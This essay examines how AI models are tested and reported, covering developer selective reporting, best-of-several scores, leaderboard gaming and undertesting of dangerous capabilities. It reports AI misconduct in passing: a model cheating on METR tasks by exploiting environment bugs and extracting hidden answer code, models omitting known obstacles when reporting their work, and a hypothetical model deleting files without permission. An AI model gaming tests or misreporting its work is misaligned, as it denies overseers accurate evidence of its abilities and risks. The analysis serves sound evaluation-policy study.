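# Incentive problems when AI models are checked only by government or only by the firms that build them

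## Who checks AI models, and why a single checker is a problem

Checking an AI model means testing it, or reviewing the tests run by its developer (the company that built it), then telling others what the model can do and how dangerous it might be. Three kinds of organisation do this work. Developers test their own models before and after release, and some governments run their own tests. Outside evaluators, which are neither developers nor government bodies and may be nonprofit or commercial, also run tests, often with the developer's permission. Much of this work focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

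People who study AI governance disagree about which checker should have the last word. A developer has a product to sell, so it has a reason to report selectively, publishing the tests, settings or runs that favour it and leaving out the rest. A government that tests alone could use the role for purposes beyond the risk that justified it, or hide its own mistakes. One proposal is to combine both with checks by civil society, meaning organised groups independent of the state and the developers, such as universities, think tanks and charities. This may not work, because outside groups also need money and access to the models, and may end up getting both from the organisations they check.

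Writers on this subject use the terms "benchmark", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, so they are defined here. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone pushes it. Examples include running a benchmark and having a chemist spend a week testing how much help with a weapon she can get from a model. An audit is a review by a separate party of a developer's claims, tests and safety practices against stated criteria, so a developer cannot audit itself, though it can run benchmarks on its own model. Auditors may run evaluations, but they may also read internal records and interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors need deep access to non-public information.

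### Three checkers at work

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, along with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, the models' ability to speed up AI research, and safeguards. OpenAI set the danger thresholds, tested the models and judged the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity and the level it calls High for biology and chemistry. The card also discloses unfavorable findings, including that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi credited the company for admitting that Astra had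 crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement.

Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results on Astra in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). UK AISI's testers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

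Irregular, a commercial firm, has tested GPT-6 Astra as an outside evaluator. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on a set of hacking tasks that use real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved anything in the top class. (The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

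In practice, the work of the three overlaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, so readers get the findings of two external checkers in a document that the developer compiled.

### The six steps of a check

Checking an AI model involves the same six steps whoever does it: choosing the test, getting access to the model, running the test, interpreting the result, deciding what to publish, and deciding what to do in response. Whoever controls any one step can distort the outcome, even if the other five are done honestly.

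The choice of test determines which faults can show up. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It developed them with the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until that autumn. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale's view that earlier benchmarks made models look safe if they refused openly harmful requests. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale found that models mostly answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use. An evaluator using the older kind of test would have reported a smaller problem without cheating. Scale's Max Fenkell also told FedScoop that models "overfit" to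 widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test rather than the skill, and that governments therefore need questions no model has seen. Fenkell has an interest in promoting such tests, but a developer that trains on public questions does gain an advantage that its score will not reveal.

Testers also need access to the model, which the developer normally controls. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, lists what a good test needs: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off the safeguards around it, a way to train it further, regular talks with the developer's own specialists, and time. It estimates that light, automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that the deepest testing takes several weeks. If a developer provides only the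 public version, or provides the full one three days before launch, the testing will find less. Governments can restrict access too. UK AISI tests under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. The British minister responsible later said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

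The tester then has to decide how much effort to put into the test. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for its simulated networks. The model's performance was still climbing when the budget ran out, and AISI expected it to go on climbing. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have described a weaker model, even acting in good faith. Bias is harder to spot at this step because a developer can benefit from either a high or a low score. It wants the highest score for a sales comparison, but may prefer a low one for a danger threshold. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it compared the model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, and claimed a better score at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2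 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in. The comparison may still be fair, but a model usually costs more to run at its maximum setting, and a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know that the settings differed.

Test scores also have to be interpreted, and the Zero Energy result leaves a lot of room for interpretation. UK AISI published a long list of caveats with it. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. On the other hand, the institute noted that bigger budgets, better tools or a human steering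 the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned in the same post that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Anyone with a stake in the answer could quote only the statements that support their side without saying anything false.

A checker can undo an honest check by not publishing the results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. That same month the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The Associated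 Press contrasts this with car safety, where US government researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Brundage and colleagues observe that when outside evaluators use non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of their work and whether it appears at all.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards, and under voluntary testing the developer makes that decision. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also credit the British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is how this step should work. UK AISI has worked towards thresholds set in advance, so that a given result triggers a given action.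 Without such thresholds, whoever makes the decision can see the score before deciding how much it matters.

### Why buyers and the public depend on a report

A person who tries out a chatbot learns how it answers her own questions, but not how often it goes badly wrong in rare cases, what it would do for someone who got around its safeguards, or what the developer's engineers saw during training. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold elsewhere, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Developers may also keep some dangerous systems for internal use and never sell them.

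Publishing everything would not solve this. Some details, such as exactly how testers defeated a safeguard, are confidential because they would help others defeat it, and much of the rest takes an expert to understand. Most people must therefore rely on a report by someone who has seen more than they have.

The same ignorance distorts the market. If one developer spends heavily on safety and a rival spends little, but both make the same claims, buyers cannot tell them apart, and the careful firm's extra spending wins it no extra customers. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI is prone to it. A credible report breaks the pattern because it lets buyers reward the careful firm. A report that nobody believes changes nothing, and one that people wrongly believe is worse because it sends them to the wrong seller.

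### One arbiter or several

There are serious arguments for leaving the job to a single checker. Developers know their models best because they hold the training records, computing power and unreleased versions, and employ many of the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. They can also test at any time without asking permission. Unlike companies, governments have classified knowledge of how hostile states and terrorists work and, where legislators grant it, the legal authority to demand information and forbid a release. UK AISI argues that state-backed testers like itself are uniquely able to use such classified knowledge in national security tests. A single checker is also quicker and cheaper, and it is clear who is responsible when it gets something wrong.

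In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (July 2025), Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argue that it is unwise to make either the public or the private sector the "sole arbitrators" of AI agents, especially agents that inform political and national security decisions. They open with the example of a defence analyst in a border crisis whose software advises her to recommend force. Her superiors want an answer, but she doesn't know how the system reached its advice. The worry has some basis, since their own benchmark of foreign policy decisions found that some models recommend force significantly more often than others. If only companies and agencies examine such systems, with nobody overseeing them, they expect the companies to overpromise on performance for financial gain and the agencies to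 avoid the political consequences of having deployed something unreliable.

Jensen and Reynolds propose a cycle in which civil society, firms and public bodies design and interpret the tests together. They accept that companies will probably keep the greatest technical expertise, but they want public institutions involved too, because they object to anyone judging alone. This includes agencies that review themselves. US federal guidance asks for an "independent" reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, but Jensen and Reynolds doubt that this shields the reviewer from political and bureaucratic pressure. In a later CSIS commentary, *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, Reynolds writes that public and private organisations alike pursue "their own parochial interests".

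The evidence for Jensen and Reynolds's argument is uneven. They can cite research showing that large firms have gamed popular AI leaderboards, but for governments they rely on more general work about bureaucracies and accountability. Their argument also fits best where a government is the customer, because an agency that bought the analyst's software would look foolish if a test exposed the software's flaws. An institute that tests a company's model before release has less to be embarrassed about, at least until it has cleared a model that later does harm.

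Jensen and Reynolds fault government for protecting itself, which leads to silence, delay and results that nobody outside the agency sees. A government can also overreach by using its testing role beyond the risk that justified it, for example to police a model's opinions or to gain leverage over a firm. Self-protection mostly affects the publication of results, while overreach affects the choice of test and the decision about what follows. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the other, so both need examining. If legislators confine a testing body to biological and cyber risks, its officials will find it harder to go after a chatbot's politics, but they can still withhold an awkward cyber result.

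## How developers make results look better by choosing what to report

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that selective reporting should fail, because buyers will assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Suppose that the products in a market range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that each seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it to buyers for free. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers assume an average product and pay for a quality of 50. Any seller with a product better than 50 then gains by proving it. Buyers now know that the remaining silent sellers have products between 0 and 50, so they pay for 25, and sellers between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. This repeats until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call the process unravelling. Buyers can treat partial disclosures the same way. If a seller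 proves only that its product is "at least 60", they assume that it is exactly 60.

If people assumed that a model had done terribly on any test missing from its developer's announcement, the developer would publish even a mediocre coding score, and nobody would have to force developers to publish bad results.

Unravelling often fails in much simpler markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research and treats the lack of unravelling as something to explain. A 2018 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog describes two examples. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Benjamin Bederson and colleagues found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones did, to stand out from worse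 ones. Buyers who took silence as a sign of poor quality would have misjudged the top schools and the cleanest restaurants.

AI testing breaks the assumptions of the argument more thoroughly. Buyers can only draw conclusions from silence if they know that the seller has something to disclose, and nobody outside a developer has a full list of the tests it ran. A missing score could mean a bad result, an unfinished run or a test that the developer never tried. To see how much cover this gives, take the same products but suppose that half the sellers never tested theirs, and that buyers cannot tell which half. Buyers now value silence at about 41 instead of 0, and every seller that tested its product and got less than 41 can keep quiet and pass for one that never tested. (The silent group consists of the untested half, whose products average 50, and a smaller group hiding scores that average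 about 21. Together they average 41, which is why a seller at exactly 41 gains nothing either way.)

For a missing score to suggest a bad result, disclosure also has to be cheap. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, lists costs that add up to about $360,000 for testing the model at six levels of reasoning effort with two versions of the test software. A small developer that publishes no score may just be saving money.

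Finally, the argument depends on quality being a single fact that the seller knows. An AI model's score varies between runs and with the test settings, so a developer may have several accurate scores for the same model and publish the highest. Buyers see a published score, so there is no obvious omission to make them suspicious.

### Which benchmark

The simplest choice is which benchmarks to show. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Someone comparing two new models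 will often find that their developers reported different tests.

Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding benchmark. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers continue to cite benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the dataset came after that report.

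Baack and colleagues could count only what developers published, so they could not measure how many bad results developers left out. They assume, plausibly, that announcements present a curated part of a larger set of internal tests. But developers also have innocent reasons to report different tests. Image generators and chatbots need different tests, and developers drop benchmarks on which most models have become nearly perfect. The dataset also leaves out model cards, which resemble system cards and may report tests missing from the announcements.

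The tests increasingly come from industry. Companies employed 43.9% of all benchmark authors in the dataset, and 49.3% of those whose benchmarks were published in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had made itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarises a review of about 110 studies, warns that using benchmarks to show off a model to customers may discourage thorough self-criticism.

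A developer can publish its weak results and still make them easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model in September 2026, opens with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths problems), ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Tables much further down include tests on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better. Astra scored 61.2 against Fable's 65.7 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 57.2% against 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI deserves credit for including these results, but few people read that far into a launch post.

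### The best of several attempts

A developer can also stick to one benchmark and take it more than once. Suppose that it has N versions of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them. Each score is the true ability plus some random noise, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of the scores land within s of the truth. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it publishes the luckiest one. On average that score exceeds the truth by:

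s × N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the chance that a single random draw from it falls below z. Raising Φ(z) to the power N−1 gives the chance that all the other versions fall below z, so the formula averages over every score with which one version could win. Working it out gives the following values:

| Versions tested | Average inflation | If s = 10 points | If s = 5 points |
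|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 | 8 |
| 25 | 1.97s | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 | 11 |

If s is 10 points, testing ten equally good versions and publishing only the best score adds about 15 points. Another fifteen versions add only 4 or 5 points more. A longer test has less noise, and halving the noise halves the gain. The same calculation applies if the developer runs a single model ten times and reports the best run.

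A developer that reports only the best score from several attempts has not lied, because the model did get that score, but readers also need to know how many attempts there were. Alternatively, someone could retest the winning version and publish the new score, whatever it is. This would remove the inflation, because the luck behind the first score does not carry over.

### Meta's 27 variants

In 2025, a dispute over selective reporting arose around Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site gives each model a strength, such that the chance of model A beating model B equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. It then converts the strengths into scores of around 1,000 or more. Developers do not choose the questions or the voters, but they could enter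 unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and withdraw them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests directly from the site from January to March 2025 to find the models under code names. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

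If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, and the error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high. The variants were probably not equally good, and the researchers could not see Meta's private scores, so they ran their own trial. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

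The paper's simulation of many more entries is less reliable because its reported results conflict. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

The paper's figure of "up to 112%" measures how much a model can improve by training on the leaderboard's data. Developers whose models appear often on the site collect more of its questions, and can train on them. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 models with openly downloadable weights shared 29.7%. They trained three copies of a small model, using training data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The share of wins rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, roughly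 level with Llama. The total increase was 26 percentage points, or 112% of the starting share. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the copy with none (65.9% against 66.5%).

The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It objected that ArenaHard is a static test with no human votes, so the 112% figure is not reliable evidence about the leaderboard. That objection is fair, though the researchers had named the test they used. Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, rather than 8.8%. The paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

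Arena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favoured large companies. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. But it promised in the same reply to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, so the earlier rules had evidently not made this clear.

Arena's own analysis found that privately testing 50 variants gave a boost of only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed. The table above supports this. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a spread (s) of about 5, while the margins in the Cohere trial imply an s of about 10, which would make the gain 22. More votes reduce s, so the inflation depends heavily on how early the operator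 publishes a score.

The note argues more convincingly that some of the difference between variants is real, so a developer can help its customers by using the leaderboard to find its best model. But this is true only if the developer releases the model that won and if the model the site's voters prefer is also the best one.

Llama 4 did not meet the first of these conditions. Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard had been customised to suit human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer after leaving the company that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer that does this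 can publish a set of scores that no single model achieved. LeCun may have had his own reasons for criticising Meta, but few insiders at any developer have been so direct.

Arena first responded publicly to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company that can enter dozens of models and withdraw the ones that score poorly still has a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses useful evidence about how the other models did.

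Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 update to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score that a model earned while anonymous stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes remove most of the inflation due to luck. If a score is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 5. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. But developers can still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The policy does neither, so readers still cannot find out how many variants a developer tested to get a score.

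### Which settings

Two people can test the same model on the same questions and get very different scores if they use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tested Astra on games that it does not release publicly, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same basic interface, and the model keeps only the notes it decides to write for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness at its maximum reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer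 designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9% at "high" reasoning effort and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". ARC Prize published all twelve results with their costs.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra led with a score of 99.9%, in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI said that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but it did not say that Sol was tested without those changes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had repeated the mismatched comparison. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous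 improvement on Sol. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a different harness, since TNW reports that it cleared every level with one built by Nvidia.

Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI made a good argument for its harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn, and it deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use both settings, so the higher score is closer to what customers get.

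This justifies reporting 99.9% for Astra, but it also undermines the comparison with Sol. OpenAI already knew that the same settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If the settings had also tripled its score on the private games, the table would have shown about 23% for Sol instead of 7.8%. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both the Standard harness, which it uses to compare developers on equal terms, and the adapter, which it uses to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

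Other numbers in the launch post changed within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) dropped from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which OpenAI said reflected a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark also rose.

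Forlini also found that a draft sent to journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at the "max" effort setting and 99.9% at "high", so OpenAI probably replaced the first score with the second. This is a small example of publishing the best of several attempts, though a note in the launch post discloses that its scores are the highest at any effort setting.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revisions, because the model version, the harness and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a number. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They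 said a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions until the scores improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

The archived copies cannot show who is right, because a rushed launch would also produce numbers that change and change back. Reuel and Hardy also complained about an omission that is harder to excuse. The system card did not say how many questions the hallucination test contained, so nobody outside OpenAI could judge whether the gap between 4.2% and 2% was noise.

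### How to count a cheat

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. It uses over 100 programming tasks, most of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual setup. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden shortcuts, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score a task that Sol had "solved" by cheating, and it worked out the time horizon in three ways:

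| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a case for each rule, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense because Sol did not do the task it was set, but 11.3 hours is too low if Sol could have done some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR without data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding a way round the test, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

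Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calculates that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. A developer could cite the 270 hours to sell the model, or the 11.3 hours to claim that it is below a danger threshold. METR published these two estimates and a third, with the rule behind each, under an agreement that let OpenAI review the post first.

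METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied.

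## How developers can find too little danger in their own models

Developers usually want their models to score high on tests, but they have reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon may commit the developer to safeguards that customers dislike, delay the launch or attract regulators. The developer therefore gains by making few attempts, stopping early, or defining the danger so narrowly that the model falls outside it, rather than by publishing the best of many attempts. Testing too little keeps a company from getting bad results, so it has none to hide.

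Finding danger in its own models costs a developer money. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it rated the model High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale, and limited the riskier hacking uses to vetted security professionals. Governments can impose larger costs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and said three days later that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign access to both. The order may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's own test results, but other developers could see that a reputation for dangerous models might cost them sales.

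Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, the company was supposed to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His claim supported his defense of removing the pause, but it was also an awkward admission for an Anthropic employee to make.

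The new policy replaces the pause with a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger and explains why it is continuing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that this is better than a promise the company would not have kept. Reporting a danger honestly now does Anthropic less harm, but it also achieves less. They expect that a report calling the risk unacceptable while still justifying a release would cause less outcry than a broken promise to pause. Anthropic still judges its own progress, and an outsider has to review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Any company that writes its own thresholds faces this trade-off, because the harsher the consequence it attaches to a finding, the more it loses by looking for one.

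### What a clean test can miss

Suppose that a model deletes files without permission in 1% of the tasks where it has the chance. A tester who runs one trial has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the true rate is p and the tester runs n independent trials, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in any of them is:

(1 − p)^n

For a 1% behaviour and 50 trials, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 0.605. A 50-trial test therefore misses the behaviour entirely about 60% of the time, while a 300-trial test misses it about 5% of the time. Rarer behaviours need far more trials:

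| True rate of the behaviour | Missed by 50 trials | Missed by 300 trials | Missed by 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |

The formula also shows which deletion rates a clean result rules out. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 50 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model deletes files less than about 6% of the time, and after 300 the limit falls to 1%. If customers gave the model a million such tasks, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 deletions. A developer's report that it found no evidence of this behaviour therefore means little unless it includes the number of trials.

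Testing with too few trials can still look thorough. If a model has 20 different faults, each of which appears in 1% of trials, a developer that runs 50 trials for each fault will find about eight. It can describe those eight in its system card, fix them and take credit for candour, while the other twelve remain in the released model. With 300 trials for each fault, it would find about nineteen.

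The same arithmetic favours an attacker. If a safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, so a tester who stops after 50 will often report a stronger safeguard than the attacker meets. The formula can also overstate what the tests show, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester learns less from 50 rewordings of one question than from 50 different questions.

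### Less time to look

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now got days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". Outsource Accelerator quotes the reply of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

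Heidecke could be right about some tests. A developer with enough computing power can run 300 short trials at once and finish them in an afternoon, so a week may be enough for those. But it is too short for the deepest expert testing, which UK AISI expects to take several weeks. Long tasks, often the best guide to serious hacking ability, are also expensive to repeat, so a hurried developer is tempted to run only a few.

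Former OpenAI staff had a different complaint. They said the company tested "checkpoints", or snapshots of a model still in training, and then released a later version. Running more trials on a snapshot does not solve this problem. Three hundred clean trials put a limit on how often the snapshot misbehaves, but further training can change that rate.

Hurry also changes what testers look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. It adds that internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may overlook how a chatbot could harm a child or a confused elderly person, even if no one decided to ignore the risk. This argument does not fully support the paper's claim that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety,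 since a developer could hire child psychologists and give them a year to test the model.

### Deciding what counts as dangerous

A developer can also avoid a bad result by no longer testing for a risk. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an outside safety researcher who found this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological weapon. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their guidelines just as their models came close to posing them. Both have a point, but OpenAI could have kept testing and published the results as uncertain.

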